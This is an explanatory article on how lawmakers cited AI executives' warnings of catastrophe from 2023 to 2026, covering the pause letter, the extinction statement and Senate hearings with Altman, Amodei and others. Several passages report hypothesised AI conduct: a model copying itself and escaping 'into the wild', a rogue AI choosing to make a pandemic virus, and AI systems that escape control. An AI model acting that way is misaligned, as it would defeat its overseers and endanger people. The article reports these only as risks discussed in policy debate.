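# How lawmakers have cited AI executives' warnings of catastrophe, 2023–2026

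## What the executives said, and where a legislature can use it

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude. An executive risk statement is a public warning of this kind from the head or a senior officer of an AI company. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have read these statements back to the people who made them, quoted them in speeches and, in a few cases, written them into bills.

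The stock of quotations is small. Three texts come up again and again, and they commit their authors and signers to quite different things.

### The three texts

The oldest warning dates from February 2015, before OpenAI existed, when Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that building a superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being, whereas such a machine could. He thought the machine was more likely to wipe people out because they were in the way of some other goal than out of malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill.

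The word "probably" in that sentence qualifies the ranking. Altman thought this danger probably topped the list, but he gave no probability of extinction and no date. He proposed policy a week later in the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which VentureBeat covered at the time in *Why Y Combinator’s Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*. He guessed that the machine was "probably still decades away" but still asked governments to regulate its development. He wanted a new agency, regular demonstrations of capability to regulators and, past a certain point, outside review of the code, all while slowing innovation as little as possible. He thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

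In a separate, looser remark in June of that year, Altman told a conference audience that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) relays the remark from a press report.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems stronger than GPT-4. It had 27,565 signatures by early May. The company heads who signed included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, Connor Leahy of Conjecture and Elon Musk, listed as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The institute's list of prominent signers includes a few DeepMind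 researchers but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, so a lawmaker who presents the letter as an admission by the leading laboratories is exaggerating.

The letter's signers asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and they raised questions about propaganda and jobs. The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction" or estimate any odds. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They also asked for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits, and liability for harm that AI causes.

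The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence, in which the signers ask the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, along with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Mostaque, Mustafa Suleyman (then at Inflection AI) and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed too, as did one lawmaker, Representative Ted Lieu of the US House. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

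The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. It doesn't specify who should act, which systems carry the risk or how extinction would come about. The center kept it short to open up discussion of the most severe risks and to let people who worried about them see how many others did. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) observed that the preamble explaining this is more than twice as long as the statement. The brevity presumably also helped to gather signatures from people who would not have agreed on any particular law.

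OpenAI's leaders were more specific in their own post from the same month, *Governance of superintelligence*. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of capability. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful systems. But people quote the one-sentence statement instead. A student's column in The Progressive in April 2026 still opened with it to argue for AI safety laws, though the writer mistook it for one declaration from a longer letter.

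### Where a lawmaker can put a quotation

The legal weight of a quotation depends on where a lawmaker puts it, and above all on whether the legislature votes on the words.

Legislators do not vote on the text of questions to witnesses, floor speeches, committee reports or sponsors' memos, which lawyers call legislative history. Duke Law's *Federal Legislative History* classes all of it as persuasive authority only, which a judge may consult or ignore. Reports from the committees that recommended a bill carry the most weight, while floor statements and hearing testimony carry less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*, modern judges who use these records mostly do so to clarify ambiguous wording or to confirm a reading they have reached by other means. Textualist judges, who hold that only the enacted words are law, are wary even of these uses. Justice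 Antonin Scalia argued that a committee report comes from a minority of members and that interested parties can manipulate the record. The Supreme Court has largely moved toward his view, and *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026) includes a survey of its many repudiations of legislative history.

The states have their own versions. In California, committee staff write an analysis for members before they vote, and courts may consult it when a provision is unclear. In New York, the sponsor files a memorandum in support of the bill, which judges use in much the same way. A press release is written for reporters and voters and carries almost no weight in court.

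Findings are different because the legislature enacts them. They open a bill and state the facts the legislature relies on. But findings generally have no legal effect of their own and cannot override the plain meaning of the sections that follow, as *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021) explains. If a bill opened with extinction warnings from three chief executives, developers would have no duties under it unless a later section imposed them.

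Findings are most useful when someone challenges the law as unconstitutional. Shobe's *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* (2019) searches almost thirty years of federal statutes and the court decisions that cite them, and concludes that judges turn to findings most often in such cases. Courts often ask whether Congress had the power to pass the law. Congress may regulate activity within a state that substantially affects commerce between states, and findings can show an effect that is not obvious. But findings alone are not enough. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court acknowledged numerous findings about the harm of gender-motivated violence and still held that Congress could not give victims a federal right to sue over it.

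Findings can also help defend a law that restricts speech, which could matter for AI laws that make developers publish safety information. Shobe counts *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), on aid to listed terrorist groups, among the cases where findings helped sustain a statute. But Devins (2001) cites an earlier speech case, *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), in which the Court noted that legislative findings would not foreclose its own review. A court could apply the same scrutiny to findings made of quotations, like those in a March 2026 data center moratorium bill. The quotations establish that an executive said something, but the court would still have to decide how far that proves the danger.

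Shobe found that when judges only have to work out what a statute means, they cite findings surprisingly seldom, and less often than they cite unenacted history. Statements of purpose, a related kind of text, fare better in *The Enacted Purposes Canon*, which argues that the Supreme Court has for decades refused to read statutes in ways that negate their stated purposes, without drawing attention to the practice. A finding can also work against the people it was meant to help. Killion recounts how the Supreme Court in 2002 took the number of disabled Americans given in the findings of the Americans with Disabilities Act as a sign that Congress intended a narrow definition of disability. Congress had to amend the act in 2008 to undo that reading.

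Shobe's account of who drafts findings helps explain how a chief executive's words can get into a bill. Political staff close to the members write the findings in plain language, while the nonpartisan lawyers who draft the technical provisions advise leaving such material to committee reports.

A sense of Congress clause records an opinion and has no force of law, even in an enacted statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *“Sense of” Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) explains. But federal agencies watch these clauses for early signs that Congress may change the law, and foreign governments read them for shifts in policy. Courts occasionally give them some weight. Killion cites a 2019 case about a slow asylum application, in which a clause favoring decisions within 180 days helped the applicant on one factor.

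In the European Union, the nearest equivalent to findings is the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in a law's preamble. They give the reasons for the law, as the EU treaties require. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions, though judges regularly use recitals to interpret an unclear article. Under the EU institutions' joint drafting guide, recitals should not contain political exhortation, which leaves little room for a quoted warning.

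### Four uses of a quotation

The simplest use of these warnings is to show that a risk exists. The pause letter does this in its first sentence, which describes the risks as "acknowledged by top AI labs", and in a footnote citing press coverage of Altman and Hassabis. Such quotations are persuasive because the speaker knows the technology and seems to have a commercial reason to play down the danger. Critics doubt that commercial reason, because a company may gain from making its product sound powerful, or from rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow (a form of regulatory capture). Even taken at face value, the extinction statement is evidence only that informed people take the risk seriously, not of how large the risk is.

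A lawmaker can also press a witness about the witness's own past words. *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* records Senator Richard Blumenthal doing this with Altman's 2015 sentence on 16 May 2023. Whether the quotation is true matters less here, because the witness has to stand by it, explain it or take it back, and the answer goes on the record.

The choice of quotation matters more when a lawmaker is justifying a duty on developers, such as testing models before release or publishing safety plans. The extinction statement does not imply a testing rule, so a lawmaker who relies on it has to propose the rule and argue for it separately. Opponents can then accept the warning and still reject the bill. The pause letter and the second part of Altman's 2015 post are more useful here because both propose measures.

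Quoting an executive to justify a duty can also shift the burden of proof. Ordinarily a company may build and sell whatever the law does not forbid, and the state has to show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. The state has little evidence to offer about a harm that has never happened, and the executive's statement fills part of that gap. The lawmaker argues that a company that believes its system could be catastrophic should have to show that it is safe. The pause letter openly shifts the burden in this way. Its signers wanted powerful systems built "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", under protocols that would make them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter takes that standard from criminal trials, where the state carries the burden, and applies it to the developer. A license that depends on proof of safety would shift the burden fully.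 A duty to publish test results shifts less of it, because the developer must hand over information but need not prove anything with it. One weakness of the argument is that Altman's 2015 warning concerned a future superhuman machine, while a duty falls on models that exist now. Another is that a developer may have no way to prove that a catastrophe will not happen, in which case the requirement works as a ban.

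Executives' statements about risk seldom promise anything, so company policies and published plans are more useful for holding a company to a promise. The pause letter also contains an early example of this. OpenAI had written that one day it "may be important to get independent review" before training a new system, and the signers answered that the day had come. But OpenAI's statement was hardly a promise, because the company had written "may" and set no date.

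## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Blumenthal read Altman a sentence from his own 2015 blog post. Altman had not signed the pause letter, released eight weeks earlier, and the extinction statement was still two weeks away. The blog post was therefore still among the strongest texts available to a senator who wanted the head of OpenAI on record about the danger to humanity.

Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal called the hearing the first in a series to write the rules for AI. Three witnesses testified under oath: Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic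 of current systems. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

### The question about Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal opened with a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He then listed existing harms, including disinformation, housing discrimination and fraud by impersonation. He said that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would put millions of people out of work.

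That worry shaped how he used the quotation. In his first round of questions, he returned to jobs and quoted Altman as saying that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He immediately suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", then asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern about employment.

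Blumenthal suggested that Altman's quotation was about jobs, but Altman had been writing about human extinction. Altman answered the easier question about jobs, without mentioning the quotation or naming a nightmare. He said he expected a significant effect on jobs that nobody could predict in detail. He said GPT-4 would fully automate some jobs and create others that he believed would be much better, and that government would have to do most of the work of softening the change. He asked the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", one that people control to a great degree and that is good at tasks rather than whole jobs.

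Altman could consistently believe both statements, even though the remark about a tool can sound like a retraction. The remark described a product on sale in 2023, while the 2015 sentence was about a superhuman machine that did not exist. A follow-up question about when a system would stop being just a tool might have led him to say more, but Blumenthal asked the other two witnesses for their reactions instead.

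Montgomery talked about jobs and IBM's training programs. Marcus thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, would replace a large fraction of jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He then said he wasn't sure a witness was allowed to do this, but he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear. "He never told us what his worst fear actually is," Marcus said, adding that he thought it was germane to find out.

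Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman first returned to the subject of jobs, then said his worst fear was that the field, the technology and the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He said this fear was one reason he and his colleagues had started OpenAI. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he added, and said he wanted to work with the government to prevent that. Blumenthal said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow OpenAI and IBM in coming forward.

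In response to the quotation, and with a push from Marcus, the head of OpenAI said under oath that his industry might do serious harm to the world. This was useful to the senators, but weaker than what Altman had already published under his own name. "Significant harm to the world" could mean a wave of disinformation as easily as the end of humanity. Nobody asked him which he meant, how likely it was or whether he still believed the sentence from 2015. He did not have to defend or retract that sentence, largely because Blumenthal had already explained it for him.

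Blumenthal may have understood the fear better than his question suggested. Late in the hearing, Altman said it was appropriate that they had spent most of the day on current risks, but that they should also discuss how to confront more capable systems, which were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal replied that he had talked to Altman privately and knew he cared "deeply and intensely", and that the danger from more capable systems might be closer than many people appreciated. Marcus also vouched for Altman's sincerity. But none of them described the danger they agreed on. The word "extinction" does not occur in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush version of the whole session that Tech Policy Press published the same day.

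### How other senators used the danger

Altman's answer was vague, but it soon became part of the argument for a regulator. Dick Durbin of Illinois, chair of the full Judiciary Committee, questioned the witnesses after Hawley. He said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He then repeated Altman's words about things going quite wrong and Marcus's warning that democracy was threatened, and asked which existing agency could meet a challenge of that size. Marcus said several could respond in part, but that the country probably needed a new cabinet-level organization. He also favored an international agency. Altman agreed that something global was needed and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could lead because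 it had power over the supply of advanced chips and the few companies that used them at scale.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear technology without quoting anyone. He said the atom bomb had put a cloud over humanity, while nuclear power might help with climate change, and that nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether Altman agreed that AI tools should need a license too. Altman did, and said OpenAI had been calling for it. Altman was also "enthusiastic" about an agency more nimble than Congress, and agreed that it should be able to revoke a license, even though Graham pointed out that this could put a company out of business. When Graham asked why he was so willing, Altman answered that OpenAI had been clear about AI's downsides as well as its upsides, "and so that's why we think we need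 an agency".

In that answer, an executive directly cited their own warning as the reason for a legal duty. Graham had not needed the 2015 sentence to elicit that reasoning. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had already proposed a digital commission in the House, later made the same comparison with a nuclear reactor, and Altman called it a great analogy.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was the only senator to ask the witnesses to consider a scenario in which AI kills everyone. He asked them to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that this might not stop them from regulating it in a way that damaged it, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community "could use artificial intelligence to kill all of us", intentionally or unintentionally, and hurt people the whole time they were dying. He then asked each witness what two or three rules they would make if they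 were king or queen for a day.

Montgomery wanted companies to disclose training data and model performance, and she wanted the law to define the highest-risk uses. Marcus proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and money for research on making AI trustworthy. Altman's proposals were the most closely tied to the lethal scenario. He wanted an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capability, safety standards with tests for the dangers in Kennedy's third assumption, and audits by independent experts. He said one such test was whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

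This was the closest the hearing came to the subject of the 2015 sentence, and it was prompted by a hypothetical rather than by the quotation. Kennedy imagined reckless or malicious people using AI, whereas Altman, in his post, had imagined a machine with goals of its own. The escape test is closer to the danger Altman described. Kennedy made only a qualified case for regulation. Two of his three assumptions were about how badly Congress might regulate AI, and he told Marcus that the FDA idea was a good one but that he was not sure he agreed with it.

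Hawley had asked in his opening statement whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. In his second round of questions, he listed lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinions, and the degradation of elections as potential harms. "Did I miss anything?" he asked. His list did not include catastrophe, although he had heard Altman state his worst fear. Without waiting for an answer, he went on to the pause letter, which he described as a call to halt further AI development for six months.

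Marcus, who had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, pointed out that it did not ask for a halt to all AI research. He now cared more about holding back releases to 100 million people until someone had made a good case that they were safe. Altman thought "the frame of the letter is wrong". He preferred audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen after the six months. He said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Blumenthal objected that rival countries would not stop, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said nobody had the power to enforce a pause. No senator on the subcommittee supported the letter's proposal, including those who wanted a new regulator.

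Little of the discussion was about catastrophe, and accounts written that day reflect this. In a summary for clients, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) listed the senators' concerns as intellectual property, disinformation, consumer privacy, and economic and job security. The headline of *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) highlighted election integrity and company liability.

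### What Altman asked for

Altman supported regulation each time he was asked, but the proposal changed between his opening statement, his written testimony and his answers to questions.

In his opening statement, Altman said that the government "might consider" a combination of "licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. In the written version, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he said that it "should consider" a combination of "licensing or registration requirements" above a "crucial threshold", with incentives for companies to comply fully. There he listed testing among the safety requirements that companies should meet, with models tested inside and outside the company before release and the results published. He also wanted a broad range of experts to keep the standards up to date, and governments to cooperate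 across borders.

The words "or registration" matter more than the shift from "might" to "should". A license would put the burden of proof on the company, while registration might only require the company to tell the government what it is building. Congress could have passed either kind of law and followed the written testimony exactly.

Neither text proposes a new agency. The idea came up during questioning, when Altman agreed to it with Graham and then put it first on his list for Kennedy. PBS's *Watch live* picked up the idea, reporting that Altman had proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke their licenses.

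Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which AI systems such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman named a model that can manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and a model that could help create novel biological agents. Less capable models from start-ups, researchers and open-source developers would fall under a lighter framework.

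A few minutes earlier, Altman had told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for "what these models are capable of today". This fits the 2015 warning better than a rule for existing products would, and it meant that the license would have imposed nothing on the product OpenAI was then selling. It is also hard to reconcile with his first example for Ossoff, a threshold based on persuasion. Altman had already told Hawley that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his areas of greatest concern, so such a threshold might have covered GPT-4 or its immediate successor.

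In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered the senators' written follow-up questions on 22 June, about three weeks after signing the extinction statement. He now supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. He wrote that licensing was common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and that licenses could require holders to assess risks before release and adopt the best available safeguards. He left open how to define the models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms unnecessarily. Kennedy and Durbin had both asked what Congress should do, and his answers to them mention neither a new agency nor the risk of extinction.

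Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of the tests a model must pass before release. Altman had recommended such tests at the hearing and offered to send a long list. Instead, he sent GPT-4's system card, a published document on the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested for them, and a description of the company's own process. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. The company sometimes set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, and sometimes relied on a broader judgment that its understanding of the risks had settled. Altman explained that OpenAI and other laboratories were still researching standardized tests for dangerous capabilities. That was a fair answer, but it meant that the licensing agency he proposed would have had no agreed test for granting or refusing a license if it had opened in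 the summer of 2023. By 2025 Altman had backed away from licensing.

### Objections from the other witnesses

IBM offered the main alternative. Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". The law would clearly define which uses posed the greatest risk to people and apply the strictest rules to them. People would have to be told when they were dealing with an AI system. Companies that used AI in high-risk ways would have to assess their systems for bias and other effects on the public. She cited the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, as consistent with this approach.

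Montgomery agreed that AI was transformative and that the stakes were high, and she did not say that Altman's fears were exaggerated. She disagreed with him about where the law should apply, which for IBM was "the point at which technology meets society". A company training a very powerful model has not reached that point, but a bank that uses AI to decide who gets credit has, and Montgomery noted that the bank is already responsible if the result is discriminatory. On this view, a warning about what a future model might do gives Congress little reason to act now, because there is no use yet to regulate.

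Several senators found this too narrow. Montgomery told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was needed, though some tools might need a license. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery argued to Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that existing regulators could act on present harms without waiting for a new body. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort AI by use. When Booker asked Montgomery whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialized agency like the one for cars, she said "Oh, absolutely", but then described its task as regulating uses.

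IBM's approach is strong on harms from a known decision, such as a loan or a hiring choice, where a regulator already has a law to enforce. It is much weaker against the dangers Altman wanted to test for. A model that can help someone make a new pathogen, or can copy itself out of the company's control, can cause harm before any customer puts it to a use on the government's list.

Marcus also wanted an agency, and he criticized the companies' preferred plan, which he said in his opening statement "boils down to 'Trust us.'" He saw no reason to trust them, given the sums of money involved and the way missions drift. He cited OpenAI, which had started out promising to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and seven years later was, in his view, largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a race over search engines.

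This is a problem for anyone who relies on executive risk statements, because a frank warning makes the speaker look responsible and can become a reason to leave the speaker in charge. Durbin's amazement and Blumenthal's thanks show how well candor was received at the hearing. Marcus believed Altman was sincere but did not think sincerity was a safeguard. According to Hendrix, Marcus told Booker near the end that even if Altman's values were good, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". Marcus had turned from technical writing to policy that February, after Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney and kept it on the market even though it had advised a reporter to get a divorce.

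Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before they were widely released. To get a license, a developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would review it. This would put the burden of proof on the company more firmly than anything in Altman's written testimony. An executive's opinion of the risk would also matter much less, because outsiders would judge the evidence themselves.

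Welch asked the witnesses what dangers a new agency would create. Altman worried that regulation might slow American companies, let China get ahead, and burden small firms with costs that only a company like OpenAI could bear. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players". Hawley thought federal agencies usually end up captured and asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Lawsuits would also be of little use against the harm described in the 2015 sentence, since nobody would be left to sue.

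Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, was also cautious about creating an agency. He said that even if Congress created ten, the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. None of these skeptics disputed the danger, and nobody accused Altman of talking it up to win rules that suited OpenAI. In his closing remarks, Blumenthal said that many industries tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules", but that he sensed a genuine willingness to take part this time.

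## Later Senate hearings, 2023–2024, and the objection that extinction talk distracts

On 25 July 2023, eight weeks after the extinction statement, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In May Blumenthal had treated Altman's warning as a worry about jobs, but this time he raised extinction himself. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that people at home in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary". He told the three witnesses that their written testimony reinforced the nightmares about AI, because they had given "objective, fact-based views" of the risks and "potentially even human extinction". He added that many other experts had mentioned the same threat. He was presumably thinking of the extinction statement, but he did not name it or quote anyone.

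He concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency that would also fund research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. He then listed rules on which he saw agreement between the parties: licenses for companies doing high-risk development, outside testing and audits, limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and transparency measures such as watermarks. Among his reasons for regulation, he said that "the dangers are not just extinction but loss of jobs." The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence* opens with a summary that covers diseases, nuclear weapons and lost jobs, but the word "extinction" appears only in the transcript below it.

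### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when they might arrive. He said bias and misinformation were already here, misuse of systems that had become good at science and engineering would come next, and autonomous models might threaten humanity in the long term. The extinction statement, which he had signed, concerned the long-term risk. He chose to speak about misuse, which he said combined "imminence and severity".

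Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, which helps to keep people safe. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge. He said current tools could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would fill in all of them within two to three years and enable many more people to carry out large attacks. Late in the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations, and Amodei gave specific years for his forecast: "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He said "we're going to have a really bad time" if restraints were not in place by then.

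Amodei volunteered this warning, and it was much more useful to legislators than the extinction statement. He described how the harm would come about and when, and he proposed requiring new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before public release, including tests by outside parties and government security experts. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the tests.

Amodei's forecast rested on thin evidence, consisting of Anthropic's own study and an extrapolation from it. He said that the officials he had briefed found the results disquieting, but no senator asked what the study had measured. He admitted that the science of testing was in its infancy, and that without better measurement the whole regulatory system would be "a rubber stamp". Altman's licensing proposal depended on the same immature science.

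Blumenthal made the danger sound closer than the witnesses had. Having read their written testimony, he said in his opening that a number of them expected the worst biological dangers in two years, perhaps less. In his second round of questions, he gave a similar timeline for "superhuman AI." He told the witnesses that they all agreed it was not decades away and said, "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." They had not agreed on that. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous models later, though perhaps not much later. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI at the University of Montreal, had said that human-level intelligence might be a few years or a few decades off, and he replied to Blumenthal that it could still take a couple of decades.

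Blumenthal then imagined an AI that decided on its own to make a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. He used the scenario to argue for an agency that would set standards and research countermeasures. Bengio supported the idea and guessed that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, though he did not explain how he reached that figure.

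Bengio, a witness, was the only person who quoted a company head that day. He reminded the senators that Altman had warned them the technology could go "terribly wrong", although Altman's phrase in May had been "quite wrong".

Blumenthal drew some specific policy ideas from the testimony. He asked about "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a requirement that AI systems can be shut down. Amodei favored a way to recall or modify models, because some that passed testing would turn out to be dangerous. All three witnesses nodded when Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to report serious failures, as airlines do. He had also heard that one company used graduate students for the kind of biological testing that Anthropic had given to experts, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed in spirit but thought it more important that the rules could change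 as people learned which tests worked.

Blumenthal would not use the warning to argue for a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, comparing the industry to a gold rush. Two of the witnesses, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for one.

The other senators hardly used the warning. Hawley said "the true nightmare" was a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10 percent, and about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for ChatGPT for between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. He took up Amodei's advice to secure the supply chain for AI chips, but used it to discuss Taiwan and decoupling from China. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about fake election videos and telephone scams. Marsha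 Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about privacy and musicians' livelihoods. None of the three asked about biological weapons.

### A framework without a bill, and a forum behind closed doors

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a bill they meant to write. Blumenthal summarized it a year later, at a hearing that Hendrix transcribed. Companies doing high-risk AI development would need a license, and an independent body would oversee them. They would have to disclose when people were dealing with AI, and they would be liable if their products breached privacy, violated civil rights or caused other harm. Most of this had been on Blumenthal's list in July, and the liability rule extended a bill that he and Hawley had already introduced to let people sue AI companies.

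In his summary, Blumenthal quotes no executive and names no catastrophe. The warnings may have helped persuade him that a license was necessary, but "high-risk" could describe a biased hiring tool as well as a model that helps someone make a virus. Senators also could not vote on a framework, and in September 2024 Blumenthal still hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly".

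Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI, so he announced a series of "Insight Forums". Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists "guarding against doomsday scenarios" among ten planned topics. The forum on that topic met behind closed doors on 6 December 2023, and the senators asked for warnings. The first of the two hours was for long-term risks, and the organizers invited written statements of up to five pages.

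*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies this danger. PYMNTS's *Senate Grapples With AI’s Existential Threats Amid Industry’s Dueling Narratives* (2023) listed Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, among those due to speak at the forum.

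Omaar (2023) gave the forum the opposing view in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, calling it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God. Omaar pointed out that new technologies have often prompted claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control, and said policymakers should stay clear-eyed about claims that are both grandiose and uncertain. This history is a fair reason for caution about such claims, but it cannot show whether AI is an exception.

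Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panelists had been calmer than the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said only that AI, if left unchecked, "poses both immediate and long-term risks". Outsiders cannot tell whether any senator read an executive's words aloud. The Senate AI Working Group's later policy roadmap drew on more than 150 experts from all the forums, so this forum's influence is hard to trace.

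### Former insiders testify, September 2024

On 17 September 2024 Blumenthal's subcommittee called four witnesses who had worked at AI companies or sat on their boards. Helen Toner had been a director of OpenAI until November 2023, and William Saunders had worked there on controlling advanced systems. David Evan Harris had worked at Meta and Margaret Mitchell at Google.

Within minutes of starting to speak, Blumenthal recalled that Altman had sat in the same seats and "shared his worst fear that AI could cause significant harm to the world". The subcommittee had been grateful for that answer in May 2023, but Blumenthal now contrasted it with the companies' conduct. He said that Altman had also promised him safeguards and red teams in a private meeting, and that "despite those self-professed fears" the companies were rushing products to market and cutting corners. The argument no longer depended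 on how likely a catastrophe was. If Altman believed his own warning, OpenAI should have been more careful than its rivals, and Blumenthal called the witnesses to say whether it had been.

Hawley remembered the same executives differently. He said they had given the subcommittee "all kinds of rosy predictions" and always seemed to have money at stake. He read Toner a reassurance from Altman's testimony, that OpenAI "conducts extensive testing" and brings in outside experts before it releases any new system, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said the company's activities could be described that way, but that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. She had already given Blumenthal the example of Microsoft releasing GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. In 2023, Altman had told the senators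 in writing that a safety board, probably the same one, reviewed much more capable models.

Hawley's quotation got a more informative answer than most of the warnings had, because a promise about testing is easier to check than a statement of fear. But it did not show that Altman had said anything false, since many kinds of testing could count as "extensive."

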